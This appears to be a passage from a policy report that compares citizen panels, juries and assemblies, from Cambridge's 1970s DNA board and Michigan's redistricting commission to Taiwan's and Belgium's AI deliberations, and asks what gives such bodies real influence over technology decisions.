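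The change from a 5–4 split to a unanimous vote is good evidence that the board mattered. Its rules also had practical effects. The Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, doubted that any other NIH-funded site had to use the weakened bacteria at P3, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the dispute, recounts that David Baltimore, a Nobel-winning virologist at MIT, complained that the city had forbidden experiments the NIH allowed. But the board took its extra precautions from other groups' reports, and a council under pressure from two universities might have found a similar compromise without the board.

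Cambridge accidentally repealed the rules in 1978. Two years later the biotechnology company Biogen, which wanted to open a laboratory there, helped the city write new rules. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Biogen accepted inspections and fees but refused to have its permit reopened every year, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on the site. The council passed the new ordinance in 1981. The oversight committee still exists, and Cambridge Day reports that about 130 companies hold permits for biological research in the city.

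According to an MIT News summary, Michael John Gorman, director of the MIT Museum, argued in the *Observer* that the Cambridge board offers AI policy a "third path" between recklessness and prohibition. The comparison between the board and AI oversight has limits. Biogen tolerated strict rules partly because its scientists wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, while some Californian companies avoided regulation by choosing more lenient towns. The board could also start from the NIH's existing scale of containment levels, whereas AI companies still largely write their own safety thresholds.

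### Two unfinished reactors in South Korea

Moon Jae-in won South Korea's presidency in 2017 after promising to halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. They were about 30% complete and had already cost $1.4 billion, according to Power Magazine. Instead of cancelling them, his government appointed a committee to run a deliberative poll. World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* reports that the state-owned builder stopped work for three months and expected the pause to cost about $88 million. Moon promised beforehand to respect the committee's recommendation, according to Aju Daily.

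The committee invited 500 randomly selected people, of whom 478 came to an introductory meeting in September and 471 voted after a three-day session in October. According to Participedia, an online database of public participation, the committee wrote two chapters of the members' 70-page briefing book, on the process and on nuclear power, and the main groups on each side wrote a chapter making their own case. This reduced the organisers' control over the arguments members read.

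In the final survey, 59.5% wanted construction to resume and 40.5% wanted it to stop for good. The committee's chairman told reporters that many members in their twenties and thirties had changed their minds during the process (Jung, 2017). Moon accepted the result within days and asked supporters of his election pledge to do the same (World Nuclear News, *South Korean president accepts public decision*).

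Moon had publicly promised to cancel the reactors but did the opposite after the panel advised it, which is unusually strong evidence that the panel influenced him. He may have been glad of the excuse, since cancelling them would have wasted a great deal of money and hurt the local economy. Even so, he would have found it much harder to break the promise without the panel's vote. The panel didn't reject his wider policy. When asked about nuclear power in general, 53.2% of members wanted South Korea to rely on it less, 35.5% wanted no change and 9.7% wanted more.

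All of this influence depended on the executive. Moon's government decided to hold the exercise, appointed the committee and chose the question. No law required him to follow the answer, whereas a binding referendum on nuclear power would have. Later governments did not have to repeat the exercise. In January 2026 the ministry responsible for energy supported its case for two more reactors with an ordinary opinion survey, in which 70% of respondents wanted construction to proceed as planned, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry Releases Results of Nationwide Public Opinion Survey*.

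### A nuclear waste jury in South Australia

In 2016, a public inquiry recommended that South Australia earn money by storing other countries' high-level nuclear waste. World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* describes how Premier Jay Weatherill's government then consulted the public in three stages. A jury of 50 people picked the issues the state needed to discuss, and officials held more than 200 public sessions. A second jury of about 350 then considered under what circumstances, "if any", the state could take the waste, which left the jury free to refuse.

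South Australia's citizens' jury on nuclear waste disposal met over three weekends and questioned more than 100 witnesses. Two-thirds of its members rejected the disposal plan "under any circumstances", and the rest would have pursued it on certain conditions. World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal* reports that the majority lacked confidence in the economic case, thought they had too little information to say yes, and objected that Aboriginal communities had not consented. World Nuclear News, which the nuclear industry's trade association publishes, complained that the jury was weighted towards people who had opted in. That concern is fair, but it applies to every panel that people can decline to join, including Climate Assembly UK.

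The New Daily's *SA citizen’s jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016) reported that Weatherill had not promised to follow the jury and at first suggested that the debate would continue. He then proposed a referendum, but the government lacked the votes in the upper house to hold one. Within about a week of the verdict, the opposition leader, Steven Marshall, had declared the plan dead. Weatherill did the same in 2017, according to a critic's article that the website linksunten reposted.

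The jury therefore seems to have worked mainly by giving the opposition a good reason to abandon the plan. The plan might have failed anyway, because it faced other pressures, including doubts among economists and objections from Aboriginal landowners. The verdict was also easy to carry out because it required no action from the state.

### Wind power in Texas

In the 1990s, Texas's electric utilities were regulated monopolies that had to file plans with the state's Public Utility Commission showing how they would meet future demand. Between 1996 and 1998, eight of them held deliberative polls to find out which sources of power their customers wanted.

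On average, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. Neither the utilities nor the regulators had expected such results, according to *Listening to Customers*, a report by a US government laboratory. In February 1998 the University of Texas announced that the first three polls had already led to "unprecedented investments" in renewable energy and conservation (UT Austin (1998)). The university was not a neutral source, since James Fishkin, who invented and trademarked deliberative polling, taught there.

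A book excerpt in The Texas Tribune (2013), a more independent source, reports that Pat Wood, who led the commission, became serious about wind power after seeing the results. But it also reports that Governor George W. Bush, who had appointed Wood, was already urging officials to pay attention to renewable energy in early 1996. In 1999 the legislature required 2,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity within ten years.

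The polls probably helped bring about this early investment, but they can't account for the much larger wind industry that followed. The National Civic League's *Deliberative Polling and the Rise of Wind Power in Texas* points out that turbines became better and cheaper, and that ranchers and oil producers saw they could make money from wind.

The utilities chose the questions and paid for the polls, much as AI companies do when they consult the public about their models. Unlike AI companies, though, the utilities had to submit their plans to the commission that regulated them, and its members and staff took part in the discussions. A company that ignored its customers would have had to defend its plan before officials who had heard those customers.

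### Denmark's consensus conferences

Denmark built a permanent institution for panels on technology. Parliament created the Danish Board of Technology in 1986 to advise it, and the board held more than 20 consensus conferences between 1987 and 2011, according to Participedia. In a consensus conference, about 15 lay people prepare over two weekends, write their own questions for experts, question the experts in public for several days, and then draft a report on what they agree on. A conference on gene therapy, held in a Copenhagen theatre in September 1995, considered, among other things, whether Denmark should allow the treatment at all (Danish Board of Technology, *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy*).

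The best-known effect followed the first Danish consensus conference, held in 1987 on gene technology in industry and farming. Parliament afterwards decided that a national research programme would not fund research on genetically modified animals. The timing is consistent with the conference having influenced that decision, but many members of parliament may already have had doubts. For *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (1998), Joss surveyed and interviewed members of parliament and commissioned a public poll. He concluded that such participation assists political decision-making and does not replace it. Such influence is hard to trace, since a politician who has read a panel's report may vote differently years later without mentioning it.

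The Danish Board of Technology chose its own subjects, so a minister could not keep an awkward technology off its agenda, but it depended on public funding. Vetenskap & Allmänhet's *Danish Board of Technology threatened with closure* (2011) reported that in November 2011 the board faced closure by the parliament it advised, a year after winning an international award for public participation. Similar institutions across Europe protested, but the board lost its public funding, and a private foundation replaced it in 2012.

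According to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, the foundation expected a turnover of about 9 million kroner (€1.2 million) in its first year and planned to run projects for outside clients. It can still organise consensus conferences, but only on subjects that someone will pay for. The US Congress had closed its Office of Technology Assessment in much the same way in 1995. Legislators cut the funding of both bodies, which were independent of the executive.

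### Open debates in Britain and Taiwan

In the summer of 2003 the British government sponsored GM Nation?, a public debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops. Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a questionnaire. The debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, said the government was "fully committed" to listening and taking account of what it heard (The Open University's *GM*). But many participants thought ministers had already decided to approve the crops, according to Just Food.

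The final report found little support for growing GM crops soon, and 86% of participants did not want to eat GM food, but these people had chosen to take part. To check whether this had biased the results, Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, compared more than 36,000 questionnaires from the debate with a representative survey of 1,363 people. In a survey that the independent evaluators commissioned straight after the debate, only 36% opposed GM food (FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004)). The questions differed, but a gap of 50 percentage points is too large for wording alone to explain. The organisers had foreseen the problem and recruited ten small discussion groups, mostly of people with no involvement in the issue, as a check on the open meetings (The Open University).

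British ministers had said they would weigh the public debate on GM crops alongside a scientific review and a study of costs and benefits. In March 2004 they agreed in principle to one type of GM maize and opposed GM beet and oilseed rape. This matched the results of large field trials, in which the beet and rape had harmed wildlife more than conventional crops did and the maize had harmed it less. Participants in the debate had not distinguished between the crops in this way. A few weeks later Bayer, which owned the maize, gave it up because the government's conditions made it uneconomic. British farmers therefore grew no GM crops, as most participants had wanted, although the debate had little influence on that outcome.

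Taiwan's vTaiwan process was also open to anyone, yet it had more effect. In 2015 the government worked with g0v, a network of volunteer programmers, on how to regulate Uber, whose drivers carried passengers in private cars without taxi licences. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* traces vTaiwan's design to an American project for public comment on draft regulations. People voted on one another's statements through a program called Polis, which groups participants with similar opinions and identifies statements that win support across the groups. Those statements helped set the agenda for a meeting on 27 August 2015, whose speakers included transport academics (transcript, archive.tw, 2015).

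In October 2016 Taiwan's transport ministry published rules for a new kind of taxi that passengers book by app or telephone and cannot hail in the street (Taipei Times, 2016). Audrey Tang credits the vTaiwan consultation with creating this category and with the rule that fares can rise at busy times, such as when it rains, but cannot fall below the ordinary meter rate (conversation on archive.tw). Tang helped to run vTaiwan and so is not an impartial source, but Tang's account is specific enough to be credible.

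Uber did not comply for years. In December 2016 the legislature raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger services from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, about $780,000 (Fortune, 2016). Uber then worked through car rental companies until the ministry moved to stop this in 2019 (Taipei Times, 2019). After several months of talks, Uber announced that it would operate under the taxi scheme. The consultation shaped the rules, but officials and legislators took about four years to make the company follow them. In its 2024 assembly on online fraud, Taiwan combined online discussion with selection by lottery.

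### When do panels on technology matter?

| Panel | Who convened it, set the question and paid | Members | Authority | Who carried out the result | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, 1976–77 | City manager, at the council's request | Eight residents whom the manager picked | Being heard | City council and health commissioner | Strong: a divided council adopted its advice unanimously |
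| Denmark, 1987–2011 | A board that parliament created; panels wrote their own questions for experts | About 15 lay people per conference | Being heard | Parliament | Moderate: one clear match, otherwise diffuse |
| Texas, 1996–98 | Eight utilities that had to file plans with a regulator | Random samples of customers | Being heard | Utilities and regulator | Moderate: the regulator's view changed, but the governor already favoured wind |
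| Britain, 2003 | Government, through a steering board | Anyone who wished, plus ten recruited groups | Being owed a reasoned reply | Ministers | Weak: the decision followed field trials |
| Taiwan, 2015 | Government and volunteer programmers | Anyone online, plus invited speakers | Being heard, with some control of the agenda | Transport ministry and legislature | Moderate: new rules reflected the discussion |
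| South Australia, 2016 | State government | About 350 people from a pool of volunteers | Being heard | Premier, who needed votes in parliament | Moderate: the opposition withdrew, but the plan was already in trouble |
| South Korea, 2017 | President's government, through a committee it appointed | 471 randomly chosen citizens | Being heard in law, deciding by the president's promise | President | Strong: the president dropped an election pledge |

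Formal authority explains little of the difference in the panels' influence. Jacquet and colleagues summarise a scale by the political scientist Archon Fung, which has five levels: personal benefits for participants, communicative influence, advice and consultation, co-governance, and direct authority. In law, all seven panels were at the middle level, advice and consultation. Only Britain's panel was promised a written response, and it had the least effect.

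Practitioners often expect a panel to matter most when a decision is pending and the decision-maker has committed in advance to follow the advice. A pending decision seems to help. The Cambridge council had to end or extend its moratorium, Moon had to finish or abandon two reactors, and the Texas utilities had plans to file. But a pending decision is not enough, since British ministers also had applications for GM crops waiting.

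There is less evidence on whether it helps for leaders to commit to a panel's verdict in advance, because only Moon promised to follow one. The Cambridge board had an effect without such a promise, and the South Australian jury probably did too. France's climate convention had a stronger promise than either, yet ministers weakened many of its proposals. Moon's promise may have been easier to keep because it covered a single yes-or-no question, so the public could see at once whether he had kept it.

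Two other conditions fit the cases at least as well. In Cambridge and South Korea, work had stopped until somebody decided. The delay cost South Korea's reactor builder money. The Harvard Crimson reported that the delay in Cambridge held up P3 experiments at MIT, whose laboratories had been ready since late December, but made little difference to Harvard, whose laboratories would not be finished until June 1977. Officials would have found it hard to shelve either report quietly. In Britain, nobody was growing GM crops commercially, so ministers could take their time.

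The other condition is that somebody besides the convenor could use the verdict. Cambridge's councillors could vote on it, a Texas regulator could question a utility's plan, and South Australia's opposition could withhold its support. British ministers faced nobody with comparable power, because their party had a large majority in the House of Commons. South Korea is the exception, because its panel depended on one man keeping his word.

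Seven well-known cases can suggest these conditions but not establish them. A panel on frontier AI would meet the first condition only if the developer had to hold back its model until the panel reported.

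## Which designs have given ordinary citizens formal power?

South Korea's panel decided what happened to two reactors because the president kept his promise to follow its decision. Other governments have given ordinary citizens a role by law. The weakest of these roles gives citizens a page in an official pamphlet, and the strongest lets 13 residents draw a state's electoral maps without anyone's approval.

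### Informing voters in Oregon

Oregon tested its Citizens' Initiative Review in 2010 and made it part of state law a year later. About two dozen voters, selected by lottery to resemble the electorate, spend several days studying one ballot measure. They question both campaigns and independent experts, then write a one-page statement of the main facts and arguments, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to voters.

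The Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review panel has no power over a ballot measure, but its statement informs voters who are about to make a binding decision on it. In 2010 one panel examined Measure 73, which lengthened sentences for repeat sex offenders and drunk drivers, and opposed it by 21 votes to 3. In an online experiment, researchers then showed the panel's statement to some voters but not others. Roughly 40% of those who saw it supported the measure, compared with about two-thirds of those who did not, according to Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues in *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (2018).

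Measure 73 still passed with 57% of the vote. An experiment shows people the statement, but fewer than half of Oregon's voters had heard of the review that year. The effect on knowledge is less dramatic but perhaps more important. Már and Gastil found in *Tracing the Boundaries of Motivated Reasoning* (2020) that reading a statement made voters' factual beliefs more accurate, even when the facts were awkward for their own side.

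Writing the review into law has not guaranteed that it happens. Under the Oregon Legislature's *ORS 250.149*, the commission that runs the review must check four months before each general election whether it has enough money for the panels. A 2023 state bill would have abolished the commission. A panel would have had nothing to review in November 2026 because, for the first time since 1966, no citizens' initiative reached the state ballot, according to News From The States' *Are we letting Oregon's initiative process become playground political weirdness* (2026).

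### The right to a reply in German-speaking Belgium

The German-speaking part of Belgium has fewer than 80,000 residents and its own parliament, which created a permanent Citizens' Council in 2019. The council has 24 members, selected by lottery for 18 months, and replaces a third of them every six months. Escobar and Elstub (2026), in *Blueprints for Democratic Wellbeing*, describe how it works:

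1. The council chooses a subject and sets up a separate citizens' panel to study it. It decides the panel's size, timetable and budget, and can start up to three panels per term.
2. The panel makes recommendations and discusses them with members of parliament and the responsible minister in a joint committee.
3. The minister or a parliamentary committee formally explains how they will carry out each recommendation, or why they will not.
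4. A year later the joint committee meets again to check progress.

Parliament can still reject everything a panel proposes. But politicians cannot keep an awkward subject off the agenda by declining to convene a panel, and they must meet the panel's members again after replying. In practice, the council is limited by the region's powers, which cover matters such as schools and social care but not defence or nuclear energy.

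The Brussels regional parliament gives citizens less control over the agenda. It holds committees of 12 to 15 members of parliament and 36 to 45 randomly selected residents. A thousand residents can propose a topic, but the parliament decides whether to take it up. The minister must then explain the response within six months.

### Drafting law in Paris

The Paris Citizens' Assembly, which the city council established in 2021, has 100 members who serve for a year. They can make recommendations and also draft a text for the council to vote on. In July 2024 the council adopted the first "citizen bill", a set of 20 measures on homelessness.

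The assembly's text was a city measure, not a national statute, and it took effect only because elected councillors voted for it. French law reserves a city's decisions for its elected council, so assembly members could not enact it themselves. Drafting the text still gives citizens some protection, because councillors who want to weaken a finished text have to amend it openly, whereas a minister can satisfy a general recommendation with something much weaker.

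Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues argue in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (2025) that permanent institutions and joint drafting by citizens and legislators produce more durable policy. Chwalisz helped design the Paris assembly, and a bill from 2024 is too recent to test the claim. Joint drafting also makes citizens' influence harder to measure, because councillors may have talked them out of an idea before it reached a vote.

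### Triggering a referendum in British Columbia

In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia let a citizens' assembly write a referendum proposal that politicians could not edit. The premier, Gordon Campbell, had reason to distrust the voting system because his party had lost the 1996 election despite winning the most votes, then won 77 of 79 seats in 2001. He promised that the assembly's proposal would go straight to the voters.

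The assembly had 160 members, with a man and a woman from each electoral district plus two Indigenous members. After almost a year of study and public hearings, they voted 146 to 7 for the single transferable vote, in which people rank candidates and each district elects several. By contrast, a parliamentary committee examined the Irish assembly's advice on abortion before voters saw any proposal.

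Legislators kept control of the rule for passing the proposal. They required 60% of votes across the province and a majority in at least 60% of the districts. In May 2005 the proposal won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts but only 57.7% of the vote, so it failed. Under a simple majority, the usual rule in referendums, it would have passed and changed how the province elects its government.

The province held a second referendum on the same system in 2009, and only 39% supported it. By then the assembly had been closed for more than four years, and its members had no official role in explaining their choice. This probably reduced support, because voters who knew about the assembly had been more likely to support its proposal in 2005. However, the campaign against the change was also better organised the second time.

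### Michigan's power to draw maps

American states redraw their electoral districts every ten years to match the latest census. Legislators usually draw the districts, which lets them gerrymander, or arrange voters to protect their own party's seats. In 2018 a group called Voters Not Politicians proposed taking the job away from Michigan's legislature, and 61% of voters agreed (Anderson, 2024, *Citizens' Assemblies in Michigan and Beyond*).

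The initiative amended the state constitution, so legislators cannot undo it with an ordinary law. It created a commission of 13 voters and fixed the selection procedure, which appears in the Michigan Legislature's *Constitution of Michigan of 1963*:

1. The secretary of state, who runs elections, mails applications to 10,000 randomly selected voters. Other voters may apply too. The rules exclude anyone who has recently been a candidate for partisan office, a party official, a lobbyist or a legislative employee, along with their close relatives.
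2. A lottery reduces the applicants to 60 Democrats, 60 Republicans and 80 people who support neither party. The draw is weighted to match the state's geography and population.
3. The four party leaders in the legislature may each remove up to five names.
4. A final lottery picks four Democrats, four Republicans and five unaffiliated voters.

More than 9,000 people applied for the first commission. The applicants were volunteers, like the members of most citizens' assemblies, and 13 people cannot represent a state of ten million very precisely. The lottery mainly stops politicians from choosing who draws their districts.

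A map becomes law 60 days after the commission publishes it, without the governor's signature or a vote in the legislature. Under the constitution, no other body may adopt a map, so even the state's supreme court must send an unlawful one back to the commission for correction.

### Avoiding deadlock

Michigan's earlier commission had equal numbers from each party and deadlocked in every round of redistricting it attempted. The new one needs seven votes to adopt a map, including at least two Democrats, two Republicans and two unaffiliated members, so no two groups can adopt a map without support from the third.

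If no map meets this test, each commissioner may submit one, and all of them rank the entries. The map with the most points wins if at least two commissioners from outside its author's faction ranked it in the top half. If none qualifies, the secretary of state picks one at random. The risk of a random choice gives every faction a reason to compromise, and the procedure always produces a map. In December 2021 the commission adopted its maps for Congress and both state chambers without using the fallback.

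### Money in the constitution

The legislature must give the commission at least a quarter of the secretary of state's general budget each year it operates. Each member receives at least a quarter of the governor's salary, a minimum of just under $40,000 in 2023. The commission can sue if the money is inadequate.

After Michigan's redistricting commission finished its maps, legislators left it out of the budget for the year beginning in October 2022, though it was still defending the maps in court. Its lawyers and staff were working unpaid by November, according to Michigan Public's *Redistricting committee awaits funding bill while facing lawsuits* (2022). Republicans, who then controlled the legislature, argued that the commission's job was over. It had already received $13.8 million since 2019, Bridge Michigan reports, and in December it sued for more than $3 million. The next month the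 state Senate, by then under Democratic control, approved $1.5 million.

Constitutional protection therefore gave the commission a good legal claim, but did not get it money when it needed it. It has been more effective against abolition. Michigan Legislature's *House Joint Resolution L* (2024), introduced by two representatives in January 2024, proposed returning redistricting to the legislature. It needed two-thirds of both chambers and then a majority of voters, and it did not advance.

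### Bad advice from experts

A federal appeals court rejected an early challenge to the commission's existence in April 2020, according to the Michigan Secretary of State's *Statement from Secretary Benson on ruling upholding the Independent Citizens Redistricting Commission* (2020). But nineteen Black residents of Detroit sued over the state legislative districts the commission had drawn for them, and in December 2023 three federal judges unanimously struck down 13 of those districts.

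The commissioners had followed the advice of their voting rights lawyer and general counsel, who told them to keep Black residents at about 35% to 45% of the voting-age population in each district. American law bars states from spreading a large minority across districts so that it can no longer elect the candidates it prefers, but it also generally bars them from sorting voters by race. Kethledge (2023), in *Agee v. Benson*, found no support for the 35% to 45% target in the Supreme Court's decisions.

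The figures came from an analyst who had studied 13 general elections and one primary. Detroit's seats are safely Democratic, so the party's primary normally decides who wins them. Black voters had shown no clear preference in the one primary studied, so the analysis provided little evidence about whether their preferred candidates could win Democratic primaries.

Detroit residents objected loudly at the time, and several commissioners had doubts. One said that stretching the city's districts into the suburbs was "not what the people want". The general counsel replied that the Voting Rights Act came first. Judges could reconstruct these discussions because the commission had to meet in public and left about 10,000 pages of transcripts. Legislatures rarely create such a record when they draw maps.

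The court let the commission correct its own work. Members started again from a blank map, with racial data switched off in their software wherever possible. The judges approved new House districts in March 2024 (*Agee, Jr. et al v. Benson et al*, US District Court for the Western District of Michigan) and new Senate districts that July. The commission dropped its appeal and agreed to pay the plaintiffs $1.8 million (*Michigan redistricting panel votes to dismiss appeal to US Supreme Court*, ArcaMax).

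In *Lottocracy as a Protector of Democracy?*, Bagenstos (2026) blames the design as well as the advice. The amendment carefully limited politicians' influence but put no similar limits on experts, and the commission hired only one outside lawyer on voting rights. He recommends exposing members to conflicting legal opinions so that they must judge for themselves. Bagenstos helped draft the amendment, which makes his criticism of it more persuasive than his verdict that the first round was a success overall. A body judging frontier AI would find the same problem harder to solve, since many of the best-informed experts work for the companies that build it.

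### Did the maps improve?

Independent evidence supports his verdict on fairness between the parties and shows that legislative control can now change hands when opinion shifts. Anderson notes that in 2016 the two parties received almost the same number of votes for the Michigan House, but Republicans won 16 more seats. In 2022, under the commission's maps, Democrats narrowly won both chambers for the first time in nearly 40 years. Republicans later took back the House, which they held by 58 seats to 52 before the November 2026 election, according to *Michigan Archives*, published by the DLCC, a Democratic campaign committee.

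The commission also limits what a president can get from a friendly legislature. *Trump's redistricting gave Republicans a head start* (Kaplow, 2026) describes how the president prompted several states to redraw their congressional districts mid-decade. Michigan's legislators had no power to do the same, though they might not have agreed on a map anyway, because each party controlled one chamber.

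Ten of the 13 commissioners can expel a colleague for serious misconduct or neglect, but voters cannot remove anyone over a bad map. In redistricting this is partly an advantage, because the wish to be re-elected tempts legislators to draw unfair districts. This justification is weaker on subjects where elected politicians have no such personal stake.

### Juries and Gdańsk's assemblies

Trial juries have held binding power for centuries. In the United States, 12 randomly summoned citizens usually decide serious criminal cases that go to trial, and they must be unanimous to convict. If they acquit, neither the judge nor a higher court can reverse the verdict. In 1670, English judges lost the power to punish jurors for their verdicts when a court freed a juror whom a judge had jailed for refusing to convict two Quaker preachers.

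Jury service is compulsory, so juries depend less on volunteers than assemblies do, although courts excuse many people and lawyers can reject others. Jurors also hear the opposing views that Michigan's commissioners lacked, because each side calls its own experts and cross-examines the other's. A judge explains the law. But juries give no reasons for their verdicts. A regulator could hardly work that way, because a rejected company would not know what to change before applying again.

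Gdańsk, Poland, gave ordinary citizens more power than most cities have, without changing any law. After a destructive flood in 2016, Mayor Paweł Adamowicz convened an assembly of about 60 residents on preparing for heavy rain, and later assemblies considered air pollution and civic participation. He promised to carry out any recommendation that at least 80% of members supported. The high threshold made it hard to dismiss a result as the view of a narrow majority, but it also let just over a fifth of the members block a proposal.

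Legally, the Gdańsk assemblies were consultations. Residents could not have sued Mayor Adamowicz for breaking his promise, and the city council still controlled the budget. After an attacker killed Adamowicz in January 2019, his successor had no obligation to make the same promise.

### What makes a decision binding

Michigan's commission and American juries each have a narrow question, a legal mandate, a legal claim to public money, and courts that enforce their decisions. Despite its legal claim, Michigan's commission had its money withheld by legislators for months. Gdańsk's assemblies also had narrow questions, but their mandate, funding, and enforcement depended on the mayor and council.

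The features reinforce one another. Michigan's constitution lists seven criteria for a map in order of priority, from equal population down to compactness, so a judge can test the commission's work against them. A court would struggle to judge the map if the commission were told only to act in the public interest. Enforcement is also easy, because election officials need a valid map to hold an election and the commission's is the only one they may use.

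Two kinds of institution are too few to show that all four features are necessary. They may also reflect the sort of power politicians and voters are willing to hand over. Nobody has yet given a randomly selected body the final say over a broad field such as energy or taxation.

### Permanent but dispensable

Researchers often treat making an assembly permanent as the way to give it influence. In *What's in a Name?*, Unegbu and Dupont (2026) reviewed 75 studies and found that scholars regularly confuse "institutionalisation" with "embeddedness". Institutionalisation covers the steps that establish an assembly, such as passing a law or setting aside a budget. Embeddedness means that officials and the public treat the assembly as a normal part of government, so that abolishing or bypassing it would be politically difficult. Institutionalisation may lead to embeddedness, but Unegbu and Dupont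 regard this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

Germany's federal parliament, the Bundestag, tried citizens' assemblies without changing how it makes laws. It set up a staff unit for them and held one on nutrition in 2023 and 2024. Escobar and Elstub report that the responsible committee ran out of time to consider the recommendations before the early election of February 2025, and that the parliament's president later dissolved the unit.

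A practical test of whether decision-makers depend on a body is to ask what would happen if it did not meet.

| Body | How long it lasts | If it did not meet |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon's review panels | In state law, but only when funds allow | The vote goes ahead with a thinner pamphlet |
| German-speaking Belgium's council | Permanent, with rotating members | Parliament legislates as usual |
| Paris Citizens' Assembly | Permanent, with new members each year | The city council writes its own texts |
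| British Columbia's assembly | Closed after its report | The promised referendum has no proposal |
| Gdańsk's assemblies | Called for one subject at a time | The mayor decides |
| Michigan's commission | Permanent, but mostly inactive | The state has no lawful way to adopt new maps |
| American criminal juries | New members for each trial | A contested serious case normally cannot reach a verdict |

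By this test, the most powerful bodies are active only some of the time. The Michigan Independent Citizens Redistricting Commission is dormant until someone challenges its maps or the state seats its successor for the 2030 census, according to its *MICRC Quarterly Reports*. A jury disbands after a single case. The council in German-speaking Belgium works all year, but a minister could ignore the topics it raises and stay in office.

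Regular work still has advantages, because staff learn how to run panels and politicians get used to answering them. Escobar and Elstub include a similar permanent council among four options for British parliaments, but warn that it could be sidelined unless its work feeds into the parliament's main business. However, if politicians depend on what a citizens' body does, they have a reason to fight for control of it. Michigan's legislators had more reason to withhold funds from a commission that drew their districts than from an advisory panel.

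## What have public deliberations on AI changed?

No government has given randomly chosen citizens formal power over AI, but ministries and AI companies have often asked the public for advice about it. That advice could change a document, such as a law or a company's rules for its models, or it could change how a model behaves or whether a company releases it. It has probably had some effect on documents, and in one experiment it had a measurable effect on a model. None of the exercises described here appears to have led anyone to release, delay or withhold a model.

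### Taiwan's assembly and the anti-fraud law

On 23 March 2024 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, part of the executive, held an online deliberative poll on "information integrity", which covered false news and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people). Participants considered whether large platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them, and how platforms should use AI to detect and label suspect content.

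According to the Taiwanese Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, 200,000 randomly sent text messages produced 1,760 valid replies, and 447 people took part. They met in 44 groups and questioned eight experts. The organisers matched the sample to the population by gender, age and region, but participants were still unusually well educated. Only 11.7% had no college education, and 92.7% needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with 53.6% of Taiwan's employees.

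Participants' initially strong support for regulation fell during deliberation. Support for heavy fines on platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity fell by 4.4 percentage points to 85.5%. Support for suspending AI systems that break the standards until they are corrected fell by 6.9 points to 83.5%. Support for requiring platforms to disclose their algorithms fell the most, from 83.1% to 55.6%.

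Audrey Tang, who was digital minister at the time, says that the assembly's three main ideas became law, that the law regulated advertisements within two months of the assembly, and that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025. Tang also says that more than 85% of members were happy with the package and the rest could live with it.

The cabinet approved a package of anti-fraud bills on 9 May, less than seven weeks after the assembly, and the legislature passed the main one on 12 July, as Chung reported in *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading* (2024). Under the cabinet's proposals, foreign platforms would have to appoint a legal representative in Taiwan and remove scam advertisements when ordered to, or pay up to NT$25 million, according to Chin's *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams*. The government could slow or block platforms for severe breaches.

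The government had been working to curb fraud long before the assembly met. It adopted an anti-fraud strategy in July 2022 and revised it in May 2023, according to a 2023 Ministry of Digital Affairs report to the legislature. In *打詐四法三讀，展開打詐新篇章* (2024), the justice ministry said it had drafted the anti-fraud laws to carry out that strategy. That press release mainly covers longer prison sentences and police powers, so the assembly could still have influenced the rules for advertising platforms.

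The digital ministry makes a weaker claim than Tang, saying that the results "correspond" to the cabinet's draft. The survey results it published include no question about scam advertisements. The assembly may have reassured ministers that the public would accept strict rules for platforms, but there is little evidence that it gave them the idea. The fall in scams is even harder to attribute to the assembly, because the new laws also gave the police and banks more powers.

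Nearly 88% of the assembly's participants also wanted the government's AI evaluation centre to test language models for information integrity. The ministry met international technology companies on 17 April and reports that they were positive about submitting their models to the centre. But it reports no binding commitment and does not describe the tests as a condition of release.

### Belgium's panel on a finished law

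Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI while it chaired meetings of EU governments in the first half of 2024. The foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, sent 16,200 invitations, received 1,070 acceptances and selected 60 people, who met for three weekends between February and April. They discussed how AI should develop in Europe, its risks and opportunities, and what politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years.

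The panel was too late to influence the EU's AI Act. Negotiators had agreed on the Act's content in December 2023, and governments gave it final approval on 21 May 2024, four days before the panel presented its conclusions. The organisers instead hoped to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029 and Belgium's future positions. They asked the panel for broad "visions", which made it hard to check later whether politicians had followed its advice.

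The panel produced nine messages. Members wanted a human to be involved in every decision made with AI, especially a decision to bomb a target. They thought the AI Act underestimated the danger of deepfakes and paid too little attention to AI's carbon footprint. At the closing event, Belgium's prime minister promised by video to take the panel's work into account, and a European Commission official said it would be useful to the next Commission. Neither statement came with a procedure for replying to the messages.

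Petit and Oleart (2026), who observed the sessions, were much more critical. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, they report that the organisers avoided giving members a definition of AI or an initial briefing. Members instead saw demonstrations of 15 applications and received a list of books and films, including books by Microsoft's president and the head of its AI division. More than 40 experts took part, but trade unions and digital rights groups were missing. The organisers then decided that members had become too negative about AI and changed the choice of speakers for the last weekend.

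Petit and Oleart call this "citizenwashing", when an authority creates an impression of public involvement without seriously considering what people say. The change of speakers is the strongest evidence for the charge, because organisers who correct members' opinions partway through can no longer present the result as the members' own. But the panel did challenge existing policy. Its demand for stricter treatment of deepfakes contradicted the law that EU governments had just negotiated, and Press Club Brussels noted the gap between members' concerns and the Act. The members' disagreement came too late to affect the law.

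### California and some smaller exercises

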